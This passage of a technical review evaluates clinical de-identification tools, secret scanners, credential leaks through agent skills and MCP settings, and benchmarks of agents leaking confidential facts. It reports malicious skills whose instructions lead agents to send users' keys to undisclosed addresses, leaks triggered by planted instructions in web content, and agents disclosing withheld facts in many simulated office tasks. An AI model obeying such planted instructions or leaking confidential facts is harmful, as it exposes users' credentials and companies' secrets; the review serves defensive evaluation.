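Of the 61 local identifiers that Sonnet missed, 38 were abbreviations of institutions, 15 were names of buildings or facilities, and 8 were department or clinic codes. A hospital abbreviation such as "TCH" looks like any other medical abbreviation to a reader who has never worked there. Palacios and colleagues argue that it counts as PHI because the hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify one child. Still, a leaked "TCH" is less serious than a leaked surname, and most people who receive the notes will know which hospital the notes came from.

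When the instructions named four kinds of local identifier, Sonnet's recall for other unique IDs rose from 54.8% to 79.1%. Recall for names rose from 92.8% to 97.1%, since one of the four kinds was staff names next to their qualifications. Overall recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because the model also began deleting clock times, test results, drug doses and words such as "mother".

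Palacios and colleagues then added examples of what to keep. Precision recovered to 82.9%, and recall fell only to 96.9%. The same changes affected other models differently. GPT-oss-120B's precision rose from 19.8% to 92.4% with the final version, while adding the local identifiers lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 points. A hospital that changes its model would have to retest its instructions.

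These gains are probably somewhat larger than another hospital would see, because Palacios and colleagues wrote the extra instructions after studying Sonnet's errors on these 100 notes, then measured the improvement on the same notes. The approach should still work elsewhere, since any hospital can list its own buildings and abbreviations. A company can also list the project names and office codes it wants to keep out of an agent's context, but someone has to write the list and keep it current.

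### Why checking the work again did not help

A model can check its own work or another model's for missed identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 such arrangements on ten of the notes. In one, Sonnet removed as much as it could and Opus then restored whatever was clearly medical. In another, three models worked separately, and the program deleted what at least two had flagged.

The best arrangements combining passes or models had an average F1 between 0.906 and 0.908, about the same as a single pass by Sonnet with the final instructions (0.907). A vote among three models raised recall from 98.1% to 98.6%, or about nine more spans out of 1,758, but required three model calls per note instead of one. When a second pass rewrote the whole note, it sometimes added commentary or condensed the text.

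Palacios and colleagues attribute this to the second pass adding no new information, so a model that could not recognize "TCH" as an identifier on the first pass would still miss it on the second.

Checking the detected identifiers can make de-identification worse. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes DeidSharp, a free toolkit that runs patterns, a clinical named-entity recogniser and a language model inside the hospital. When the language model reviewed its own findings on a set of nursing notes, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. Burkin built the toolkit, so this unfavourable result is more credible than its good scores.

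Combining detectors that had learned from different material worked better. On the same nursing notes, the language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and the clinical recogniser alone found 87.0%. Deleting whatever either one flagged raised recall to 98.7% but lowered precision from 87.6% to 57.1%. Most of the gain in recall was in place names, where the recogniser caught 19 of the 23 that the language model had missed. Tyagi and colleagues' combination, described in the previous section, gained only two points of recall from a lower starting point, so the benefit depends on whether the added detector has learned something the other hasn't.

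### Errors in the gold standard

Three people labelled the Texas notes. Their training covered local identifiers as well as those on HIPAA's list, and they took difficult cases to a cancer doctor. They still missed many of the hospital's abbreviations, building names and operating-room codes. The models redacted 414 items that the labellers hadn't marked, which led Palacios and colleagues to look again. They had 49 of these items reviewed, and an expert confirmed that all 49 were identifiers.

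The 49 items involved 22 different terms. Palacios and colleagues marked every occurrence of those terms in the ten notes where the models and the labels disagreed most. This added 227 spans to the original 1,531. They then scored Sonnet again on the same ten notes:

| Instructions | Recall, original labels | Recall, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.2% | 84.7% |
| With local identifiers named | not given | 98.0% |

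With the standard instructions, Sonnet missed about 43 spans under the original labels and about 269 under the corrected ones. The difference nearly equals the number of spans added in the correction, so Sonnet had missed nearly all of them. The original score was so high because the annotators had overlooked the same terms.

The 12.5-point fall is for ten notes chosen for their disagreements, and the fall would be smaller on most notes. By a rough calculation, if all 414 unmarked items were real and the standard instructions had missed every one, recall on all 100 notes would be about 89% instead of 96%.

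Such errors affect some published figures more than others. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a large research collection of records from a Boston hospital. They checked 2,000 places where the labels and a detector disagreed and found only four identifiers that the labels had missed, all single initials, and 90 ordinary words wrongly labelled as identifiers. Missing labels inflate recall most when the detector misses the same type of identifier, as with the Texas abbreviations.

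Labels can also be biased towards a tool whose output was used to make them. The people who labelled Burkin's nursing notes worked partly from the output of an early version of deid, which may partly explain deid's good scores on those notes.

Published scores are also hard to compare for simpler reasons. Aghakasiri and colleagues' survey of language models for de-identification reports that GPT-4, given no worked examples, had an F1 of 0.58 on i2b2 notes in tests by Sousa and colleagues and 0.99 in tests by Yashwanth and Shettar. Some papers report only accuracy, the share of all words classified correctly, which is almost meaningless when identifiers are rare. About 4.7% of the words in the MIMIC summaries that Aghakasiri and colleagues used belong to identifiers, so a program that deleted nothing would be 95% accurate. Presidio was only 92% accurate, even though it found 80% of the identifying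 words.

### From one hospital to another

A model trained on i2b2 notes found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Burkin cites these figures from Moore and colleagues, who measured recall for names on six sets of notes. In the table below, RoBERTa is the trained model, and the other three tools use rules and dictionaries.

| Notes | RoBERTa | PyDeID | deid | Philter |
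|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2014, Boston | 72.2% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 90.2% |
| i2b2 2006, Boston | 62.5% | 47.2% | 38.8% | 47.8% |
| Nursing notes, Boston | 38.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 67.5% |
| Pathology reports, Australia | 81.7% | 85.6% | 70.0% | 76.5% |
| Radiology reports, Toronto | 14.2% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 55.8% |
| Radiology reports, Hamilton | 63.1% | 93.3% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Burkin quotes the numbers correctly, but they are weak evidence that dictionaries beat trained models. The two tools that found 97% had an advantage because their developers built them on notes from the same hospital as the test notes. Philter, which didn't have that advantage, found 67.5%. The test also contained only 228 name words, 22 from patients' names and most of the rest from staff names. On the 2006 i2b2 notes, the trained model beat all three dictionary tools.

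The 39% isn't typical of models trained on i2b2 either. Burkin ran a different RoBERTa model, also trained on the 2014 notes, on part of the same nursing collection, and it found 87.0% of all identifiers. Names make up about a third of the identifying words there, so a model that missed 61% of them could hardly have scored that high. Moore and colleagues' figures also contain an error. They list 2.83 missed name words per 1,000 words for their RoBERTa model on these notes, but only about 2.2 words per 1,000 are names.

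In the table, every tool's recall varied by at least 42 points from one set of notes to another. On the Toronto reports, even the best of the four tools missed more than two in five name words.

Recall can also vary widely between departments of one hospital. Palacios and colleagues also tested their systems on 49 neurology notes from Texas Children's, which another group had labelled. TiDE found 97.6% of the identifiers in these notes, more than any of the language models, but only 75.9% of those in the cancer notes. Turning on its search for known patient details barely changed the neurology result (97.1%). The neurology notes contained few local identifiers, and their creators had built the set for TiDE. A hospital that tested TiDE only on these notes would have expected it to miss about one identifier in forty, although it missed about one in four in the cancer notes.

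Detection transfers between datasets much better for some types of identifier than for others. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) released 1,381 Stanford notes, chosen to cover a wide range of patients and note types, with 10,229 labelled spans. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 13,000 other Stanford notes and used these labels to train a DeBERTa classifier small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The table shows the classifier's recall on SHIELD and on the 2014 i2b2 notes.

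| Identifier | Stanford | i2b2, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's name | 90% | 85% |
| Patient's name | 88% | 79% |
| Hospital | 79% | 39% |

Dates, ID numbers and phone numbers transferred well to a third set, of radiology reports, with recall between 94% and 99%. In Posada and colleagues' own results, an older model trained on radiology reports found 87% of the hospital names in the i2b2 notes, although it had never seen that hospital system's records. This gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that hospital names are inherently hard to transfer. The model found no locations, because its training labels did not include them, so the choice of training labels may matter as much as the hospital.

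Locations were hard to find even without a transfer. Four large language models, given only instructions, found at most 66% of the locations in SHIELD, though they did well on dates and phone numbers.

The OpenAI Privacy Filter did poorly on clinical notes. Burkin tested it and other tools on nursing notes with surrogate identifiers, and on MIMIC discharge summaries in which a program had replaced earlier redactions with invented details. The table excludes Burkin's own toolkit because Burkin had tuned it on other notes from the nursing collection.

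| Tool | Nursing notes, recall | Nursing notes, precision | Discharge summaries, recall | Discharge summaries, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

With its default settings, the filter missed about two thirds of the identifiers in the nursing notes and an even larger share of those in the summaries. Part of the reason may be that it looks for private people and private dates, while clinical notes are full of staff names and the dates of routine tests. A clinic could train the filter further or lower its threshold, but one that put it between an agent and patient records without changing it would get far less protection than OpenAI's published recall of 98% suggests.

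A score can depend heavily on how researchers build the test. In the discharge summaries, Stanford/Penn, a model trained on clinical text, found 99.3% of the identifiers whose type was clear from the surrounding words, such as a surname after "Dr". Where the type was unclear, Burkin's program had inserted a first name or surname, and the model found only 40.7% of these. Some of the inserted names may read less naturally than real ones would. The scoring was also lenient, since any overlap counted as a match. Philter's score in the summaries falls from 99.4% to 83.3% when measured by characters removed.

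Models sometimes transfer well to a different type of clinical note. Zambare and colleagues trained a small BERT classifier on about 160 referral letters from Alberta, and it found 98% of the identifying words in MIMIC discharge summaries. Qwen-7B, a larger model, found only 64% of those words in the summaries after training on the letters. The BERT classifier also found 98% when trained on the summaries and tested on the letters. But the identifiers in both sets came from the same name-and-address generator, with its US settings. Because the style of the names stayed the same, the test was easier than a move to a new hospital.

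### Differences between patient groups

A tool can protect some patients less well than others, which an overall miss rate can hide. To test this, Zambare and colleagues trained models on notes with US identifiers, then replaced the identifiers in the test notes with invented ones in the style of other countries, keeping the notes in English. The table shows recall for two of these models and for two others: obi-deid-bert, a free model that hospitals can download, and Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model given instructions and one example.

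| Style of identifiers | BERT | ClinicalBERT | obi-deid-bert | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 99% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| French | 83% | 87% | 90% | 97% |
| Mandarin | 80% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| Hindi | 80% | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Spanish | 77% | 84% | 84% | 95% |
| Bengali | 75% | 97% | 93% | 96% |

BERT missed 1% of identifying words when the identifiers were from the US and 25% when they were Bengali. The test changed addresses, phone numbers and institutions as well as names, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from names alone. A patient in Houston with a Bengali name usually has a Texas address and phone number, which BERT would probably find, but the test gives reason to worry that it would miss the name, which matters most.

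Llama 3.3 70B performed much more consistently, but it deleted many harmless words. Its precision on US identifiers was 75%, compared with 99% for BERT. It was also far slower, processing about 10 words per second to BERT's 2,000 or so on the hardware Zambare and colleagues used. At that speed, an agent would wait more than eight minutes for Llama to redact a 5,000-word record.

More varied training data closed most of the gap with little downside. After training on identifiers in all the styles tested, including British, Australian and Canadian ones, BERT found at least 99.5% of identifiers in every style. Zambare and colleagues also left one style at a time out of training and tested on it. BERT still found between 98.1% and 99.7% for the five non-English styles, so it had learned more than a list of names. ClinicalBERT did slightly worse, with 95.1% for Mandarin. All of these identifiers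 came from one generator, which has few names for some languages, so recall on real patients could be lower.

Detection rates for men's and women's names mostly differed by less than five percentage points, and Zambare and colleagues conclude that there is no disparity. But a five-point gap can matter when detection rates are this high. A tool that finds 97% of men's names and 92% of women's misses women's names more than twice as often. Zambare and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that how well most tools detect patients' names differs significantly by gender and race.

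The Texas study doesn't show whether newer language models de-identify records equally well across patient groups. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups, because the details that would define the groups were among those they were removing.

### The cost of deleting too much

Many tools with high recall achieve it by deleting more text. But in Burkin's nursing notes, deid found more identifiers than Philter while removing only 0.2% of the ordinary text, compared with Philter's 7.8%. Deleting "the" does no harm, but deleting a drug dose could change a patient's treatment.

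Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong deletions by each of several tools and judge whether each deletion changed the clinical content. The study used the MIMIC discharge summaries and a set of referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta. The last column of the table is only a rough estimate because it multiplies each tool's total number of wrongly deleted words by the share of sampled deletions that changed the content.

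| Notes | Tool | Words wrongly deleted | Changed clinical content | Harmful deletions, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT plus Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 830 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 18,485 | 4% | 810 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,404 | 18% | 430 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 27,900 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 8,700 |
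| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | 50,158 | 50% | 25,300 |

Llama probably did the least damage overall on the referral letters because it made so few wrong deletions, although it looks worst if one compares only the shares, as Aghakasiri and colleagues do. It also had the highest recall on the letters, at 99%, so finding more identifiers doesn't have to mean losing more medical information.

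The shares are low for the letters, probably because the labels left out doctors and clinics, so deleting a doctor's name counted as an error even though the medical content stayed the same. In the discharge summaries, more of the wrong deletions affected diagnoses, procedures, medicines and test results. Across both sets, physicians rated 68% to 87% of the harmful deletions as having a high clinical impact.

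The estimates come to about 4 harmful deletions per discharge summary for ClinicalBERT and 13 for Llama, averaged over 2,000 summaries, though most of the text survives. Aghakasiri and colleagues also built an automatic measure, in which a language model compares each passage before and after redaction. By that measure, the tools preserved the clinical meaning of roughly 95% of the passages in the referral letters. The measure agreed fairly well with human judgement on the letters and less well on the discharge summaries.

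Aghakasiri and colleagues compared three of the tools by note length and found that their F1 fell by 5% to 25% as the notes got longer. This is a concern for agents, which may read a patient's whole history in one task.

The harm a wrong deletion does to an agent's work also depends on what replaces the text. If a placeholder replaces a dose, the agent can see that something is missing and ask for it. If the redactor mistakes the dose for an ID number and substitutes a surrogate number, the agent reads a false dose and has no reason to question it.

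## How much secret scanners miss

Secret scanners search files for credentials such as passwords and keys. Developers have used them for years to check code before publishing it, and a redactor can apply the same rules to the text an agent reads. Many credentials are easier to find than a patient's name because the companies that issue them give them a distinctive format. Others, such as passwords people make up, can look like almost any other text.

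### How a scanner recognises a credential

The most reliable clue is a fixed format. Many access key IDs from Amazon Web Services (AWS) start with `AKIA`, and many GitHub access tokens start with `ghp_`. The scanner looks for the prefix followed by the right number of permitted characters. Ordinary text hardly ever matches such a pattern by chance.

Some keys are random strings with no prefix, so scanners also measure how random a string looks, usually by its Shannon entropy. Each different character contributes −p × log₂ p, where p is its share of the string, and the sum is the score in bits per character. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0, while a string of eight different characters scores log₂ 8 = 3. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a method that flags strings scoring at least 3.5 if they also have a label that suggests a secret, such as `apiKey`.

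Entropy is a poor way to detect passwords. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so no password shorter than 12 characters can reach 3.5. "Summer2026!" scores 3.1. `questionPanelId`, a harmless name from the web code Gorijala studied, scores 3.6, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag the name. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) defines passwords partly by their low entropy, as short secrets that score below 3.5.

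The scanner must then rely on the surrounding text. It can find `password = "Summer2026!"` from the label, and it can find the same password in a database connection string because the standard layout shows where the password goes. But it has little context to use if a colleague wrote "try Summer2026! on the test server" in a notes file. Trained classifiers can use more of the context, but even OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which had 96.5% recall on the code in CredData, missed most secrets that had no clue in the text around them.

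Some scanners can also test a suspected key on the service that issued it. A key that works is certainly real, so testing reduces false alarms. But it can't recover keys that the scanner didn't flag, and the scanner has to identify the right service, which it usually can't do for private keys, custom tokens and passwords. According to Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026), a summary of research by the scanning company GitGuardian, a security team that dealt only with validated credentials would overlook 46% of the critical ones.

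Validation is also less useful for redaction than for cleaning up old code. Each check takes time and, as Gorijala points out, leaves a log entry at the service and may set off a security alert. A redactor can remove anything that looks like a key, whether or not it still works.

### Gitleaks and TruffleHog compared

Gitleaks and TruffleHog are widely used free scanners. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (September 2026), Mishra compared them with the scanner in GitHub Autopilot, a tool Mishra wrote. The main comparison used 400 invented credentials, 40 for each of 10 types, with live validation switched off.

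Mishra's scanner found all 400 secrets in the first set, Gitleaks found 80% and TruffleHog found 60%. Gitleaks correctly rejected the login tokens in that set because they contained only random characters. It found 90% of a second set, in which the tokens had a realistic internal structure. Mishra's scanner accepted the random tokens because its rules check little more than the prefix, the permitted characters and the length.

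Mishra warns against using these figures to rank the tools. Each scanner found either all 40 credentials of a type or none, so the test amounts to 10 observations, not 400. Mishra's scanner found every type that TruffleHog found, plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same scanner 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time. Ranking them reliably would take a test with more types of credential.

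TruffleHog's score is also low because Mishra put only one credential in each file. A program needs both a key ID and a secret access key to log in to AWS. TruffleHog found none of the AWS key IDs when they were alone, but all of them when the matching secret was in the same file. In a separate comparison of file layouts, TruffleHog's overall detection rate was 67% for credentials on their own, 83% for those with their companions, 83% in a realistic settings file, and 100% when several credentials shared a file.

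Requiring both the key ID and the secret makes sense for stored code, since the ID alone doesn't grant access. But an agent may read the ID in a settings file and the secret in a command's output several steps later. A redactor that ran TruffleHog on each output separately could miss both, leaving a working pair in the context. Mishra didn't test this.

Detection can also depend on a key's last character or its position in a line. Mishra placed credentials in the forms they take in real code, such as quoted values, settings files and web addresses. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.7% in almost every form, but only 52% when the credential ended in one particular character. About 1 in 64 keys of the worst-affected types end that way. A different fault made Gitleaks miss six of the nine types it normally detects when they appeared in one common position. TruffleHog had no such trouble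 with the types it covers.

These faults are specific to particular versions and are easy to repair once noticed. The developers missed them because their test examples all put the key in a standard position. Mishra's first repair fixed the original fault but broke two rules in a new way. A team that reuses scanner rules on tool outputs should therefore test them on tool outputs, where keys appear in many forms that are rare in source code.

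False alarms were rare. TruffleHog raised the most, with about 68 in 292,527 lines of real code, or one for every 4,300 lines. When run on ordinary code, these scanners would remove very little that an agent needs, unlike some of the clinical tools.

### The 194 credentials in web applications

Gorijala tested scanners on real credentials. During an authorised security review of about 2,000 web assets at one organisation, Gorijala found live credentials in the material that 113 applications send to visitors' browsers. Many such credentials never appear in the source code. The build system inserts them when it assembles the application, so a scanner that checks the source finds only a placeholder.

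The benchmark consists of 194 credentials from the finished code of those applications. Gitleaks was not among the nine scanners tested.

| Scanner | Found, of 194 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 78.4% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6.2% | 66.7% |
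| Nuclei | 7 | 3.6% | 100% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 3.6% | 46.7% |
| Cariddi | 2 | 1.0% | 100% |

Gorijala developed SecretSifter, the scanner with the best result. To make the comparison fairer, Gorijala used a version of SecretSifter published before the benchmark existed and gave four of the other scanners, including TruffleHog, six extra rules for formats common in the data. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. A few rules written for one organisation made a large difference, as did the list of local terms at Texas Children's Hospital.

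TruffleHog did well on credentials with a fixed format, finding all 11 JSON web tokens (a standard kind of login token) and 5 of the 6 Google keys. It missed all three ordinary user credentials, which only SecretSifter found.

The largest group was 54 keys for a Microsoft gateway that controls access to other services. Each key is a string of 32 digits and letters with no prefix, so it looks much like the file hashes that are common in production web code. Broad patterns for such strings contributed to SecretFinder's 1,402 false alarms. Neither SecretFinder nor TruffleHog found any of the 54 keys, even though the six extra rules included a pattern for this exact format. Gorijala doesn't explain why, so that part of the result needs checking.

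To build the gold standard, Gorijala had Claude Opus 4.7 read the code, without access to any scanner's results, and list every value it classified as a serious secret. After human review, an analyst added credentials the model had missed. GPT-5.5 checked 247 candidates from Claude's list, including repeats, and agreed on 207 (84%).

By the counts in Gorijala's paper, the nine scanners together missed 43 of the 194 credentials. SecretSifter found 151, including everything that the other eight found. Gorijala says that no scanner found 27 of the credentials (13.9%), but those are only the ones that the analyst alone spotted. The scanners also missed 16 that Claude found.

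Even the figure of 43 is uncertain. A breakdown by type shows SecretSifter finding 189 of the 194 credentials, which would mean it missed only five. Gorijala says this is because some credentials have more than one type label. But the sizes of the eight types add up to exactly 194, so the table seems to count each credential once.

The gold standard has other weaknesses:

- Like the labels on the clinical notes, it may be incomplete.
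- No second model checked the 27 credentials that the analyst added.
- Claude's own score of 85.6% isn't a fair measure of how well a language model would do, because Claude helped write the answers.
- Gorijala found the 113 applications with the same general method that shaped SecretSifter, so applications whose credentials that method overlooks may be missing.

All the data also comes from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other companies. Still, TruffleHog's rise from 7.0% to 49.6% shows how little a scanner may find when its rules don't cover the formats a company uses.

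### How agent skills print credentials into the context

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a task, such as searching a company's email. The agent program puts the instructions in the model's context, and the model runs the scripts when it needs them. On many systems, those scripts can read the same credentials as the user who installed them.

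In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for signs that a skill handled credentials, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials and tracked where the credentials went. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials.

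Of the 520 skills, 83 were malicious and accounted for 337 of the 1,708 separate issues. Most of those involved remote control of the user's computer or disguised code. The other 437 skills had 1,371 issues, which Chen and colleagues attribute to careless development:

| Leak | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
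| Passed insecurely, such as on a command line | 110 | 77 |
| Left in temporary files, command history or similar | 5 | 5 |

Printed credentials thus make up 73.5% of the careless leaks and 59% of all 1,708 issues. Usually a developer adds a line that prints a token to check that a login works, then forgets to remove it. The token appears only on the developer's or user's own screen when a person runs the script, but when an agent runs it, the agent program adds the output to the context, and the token reaches the model provider as the key in the `ps` listing did. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens.

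A scanner that checks the skill's files can't find such a token because the script contains only an instruction such as `print(token)`. The script gets the value from a settings file, the computer's environment or a login service when it runs. A more thorough program could trace where the script sends its variables, as Chen and colleagues' analysis does to some extent, but an ordinary secret scanner looks for the values themselves.

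The written instructions can also contribute to a leak, for example by telling the agent to pass the user's key to a script that sends it to an undisclosed address. Neither the instructions nor the script contains a key, and each may look harmless on its own. Chen and colleagues judged that 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through this kind of combination of instructions and code.

They recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from script output before it enters the context, an approach that a later section covers.

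Some of the study's other claims are weaker. Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials in normal use, but 237 of the skills leaked in no more than one of three ordinary runs. These were counted as vulnerable because they leaked when a web page or other content contained planted instructions to reveal the key. The study also found that the histories of about 72% of the skills with credentials written into them mention AI coding tools. It doesn't give the same figure for skills that don't leak, so this can't show that the tools made leaks more likely.

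The 3.1% figure may be too low because the initial search relied on keywords, the code analysis didn't follow a credential from one variable to another, and each run lasted at most two minutes. The rate may also differ in other marketplaces. After the researchers reported the skills, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious ones and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into the files, but some of the removed credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

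### Credentials in public code and agent settings

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025 (McDaniel of GitGuardian, *GitGuardian Agents Analysis*, 2026), 34% more than the year before (The Hacker News, *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It*, 2026). GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services, an increase of 81%, according to its announcement of the annual report behind these figures (2026).

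The same research covered settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different credentials in these files. The most common types that worked were Google keys and PostgreSQL connection strings. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites the survey's finding that 2,117 of the 24,008, or about 9%, were valid. The rest may include keys that their owners had cancelled and credentials that could not be tested automatically.

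GitGuardian partly blames the documentation for MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools, because its instructions often have users put credentials directly in a settings file. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a service grant a program limited access without giving it the user's password. If an agent opens one of these settings files to fix a broken connection, the keys in it enter the context unless a redactor catches them or a separate program holds them, an arrangement described in a later section.

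Truffle Security's count of working credentials is much lower than GitGuardian's total but may be more alarming. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports on a scan of 224 million public repositories by the company, which makes TruffleHog. In July 2026, it tested every suspected credential in a copy of the code from August 2025 and found that 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than two years. GitGuardian's figure is larger partly because it includes every new leak in a year, whether or not the credential still works.

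Truffle Security also gives some evidence of how well scanning prevents leaks. GitHub now blocks developers by default from publishing credentials that it recognises, which roughly halves how often those types reach public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials had a format that the block doesn't recognise. This figure isn't the block's miss rate, because many of the credentials predate the block and the block has made the types it recognises rarer. The count also leaves out passwords that can't be validated because there is no known service to test them on.

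Agents at work spend much of their time in companies' internal code, which is checked less carefully than public code. GitGuardian found that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain a credential.

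## Confidential information that has no fixed form

A secret scanner can look for a known prefix, a nearby label or a random-looking string, but a merger plan may contain none of these. Suppose an agent opens an email that says, "We'll start at 30, but the board will go to 42." A named-entity recogniser would find at most two numbers to label, yet the sentence reveals the company's negotiating position. A list of forbidden phrases wouldn't help much, because a colleague could reveal the same thing by writing "there's another 12 if they push". An unpublished design can be even harder to mark, because the secret may be the combination of a parts list, a test log and a chat about why the last version overheated.

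Confidential business text doesn't look statistically unusual either. Tyagi and colleagues measured how well the probability a language model assigns to a passage separates sensitive text from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.88 for private values planted in program code, but 0.53 for documents containing information that a written policy prohibits disclosing. An earlier check on a validation sample had given 0.74 instead of 0.53, so a company that tried the method on a small sample of its own documents could overestimate how well it works.

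### Who may know what

Whether the 42 is a secret depends on who reads it. The buyer's finance director needs the number, and the seller must not see it. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, information comes from a setting with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, explains that a privacy violation is a breach of those norms, so sending sensitive text is not a violation in itself.

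The theory describes any flow of information by five things: the person or organisation it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Most detectors check only the type of information. That works tolerably for credentials, because hardly anyone should receive them, but not for the 42.

A company might let the model provider process its merger file under a contract that forbids keeping the text, much as it lets an outside law firm read the file. The main danger then is that the agent will reveal the file's contents in what it writes to other people.

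*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger in 125 simulated office tasks. An agent searched emails, chats and meeting notes, then wrote to a colleague, a manager or someone outside the company. Each task normally had four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. GPT-5 passed on 93.0% of the needed facts, but it disclosed at least one of the facts it should have withheld in 27.8% of tasks. Across nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that disclosure rate ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53.1% of the needed facts.

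Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its violation rate to 21.3%, but it conveyed only 81.0% of the needed facts. When asked to consider the roles of sender and recipient, it had a violation rate of 22.1% and conveyed 84.9% of the needed facts. These scores are approximate because the model that judged disclosures agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

Redacting the context once can't solve this problem, because an agent may write to both the finance director and the seller during the same task. The agent needs the 42 to brief the director, but if the redactor leaves it in, the agent may tell the seller.

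### Counting facts instead of words

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) defines "sensitive" in a written policy, which the redactor receives along with the text, instead of building the definition into the detector. The benchmark contains 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. Its 187 policies range from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information.

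They score a redaction by the facts that remain. A proposition is the smallest unit of information that a reader can infer from a text, whether or not a sentence states it outright. The collection has 8,053 propositions, or about 16 per text. A language model drafted the propositions and policies, and two people reviewed them. After redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each proposition still follows from what is left. Two scores come out of this:

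- Security is the share of sensitive propositions that the redactor removed.
- Utility is the share of harmless propositions that it kept.

Deleting the whole text gives 100% security and 0% utility, and leaving it alone gives the reverse.

One of the Enron emails shows how the scoring works. Phillip Allen asks Jim to help him find financing for a block of 134 apartments in San Marcos. One policy protects sensitive financial information, including investment details and negotiation terms. Suppose a redactor turns the email into this: "Jim, can you help me finance a 134-unit apartment complex in San Marcos? How are such deals normally financed? Phillip Allen." The table lists the original email's ten propositions, two of them nearly identical, with two possible readings of the policy.

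| Proposition | Narrow reading | Broad reading | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, a builder and perhaps others are involved | Sensitive | Sensitive | Removed |
| Allen wants interim financing without personal guarantees | Sensitive | Sensitive | Removed |
| A "forward commitment" could reduce the equity needed (listed twice) | Sensitive | Sensitive | Removed |
| The land purchase closes in mid-January | Sensitive | Sensitive | Removed |
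| The builder will share his financial statement | Sensitive | Sensitive | Removed |
| The project has 134 units | Harmless | Sensitive | Kept |
| It is in San Marcos | Harmless | Sensitive | Kept |
| Allen asks how such deals are normally financed | Harmless | Harmless | Kept |
| He asks about moving from interim to permanent financing | Harmless | Harmless | Removed |

On the narrow reading, the rewrite removes all 6 sensitive propositions and keeps 3 of the 4 harmless ones, so security is 100% and utility is 75%. It loses the last question because the word "interim" hints at the kind of loan Allen wants. If the size and location of the project also count as investment details, the same rewrite removes only 6 of 8 sensitive propositions and keeps 1 of 2 harmless ones, so security falls to 75% and utility to 50%.

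Masking only "forward commitment" and "mid January" would remove 3 of the 6 sensitive propositions on the narrow reading and keep all the harmless content. The wish to avoid personal guarantees would remain in the text because no single term reveals it.

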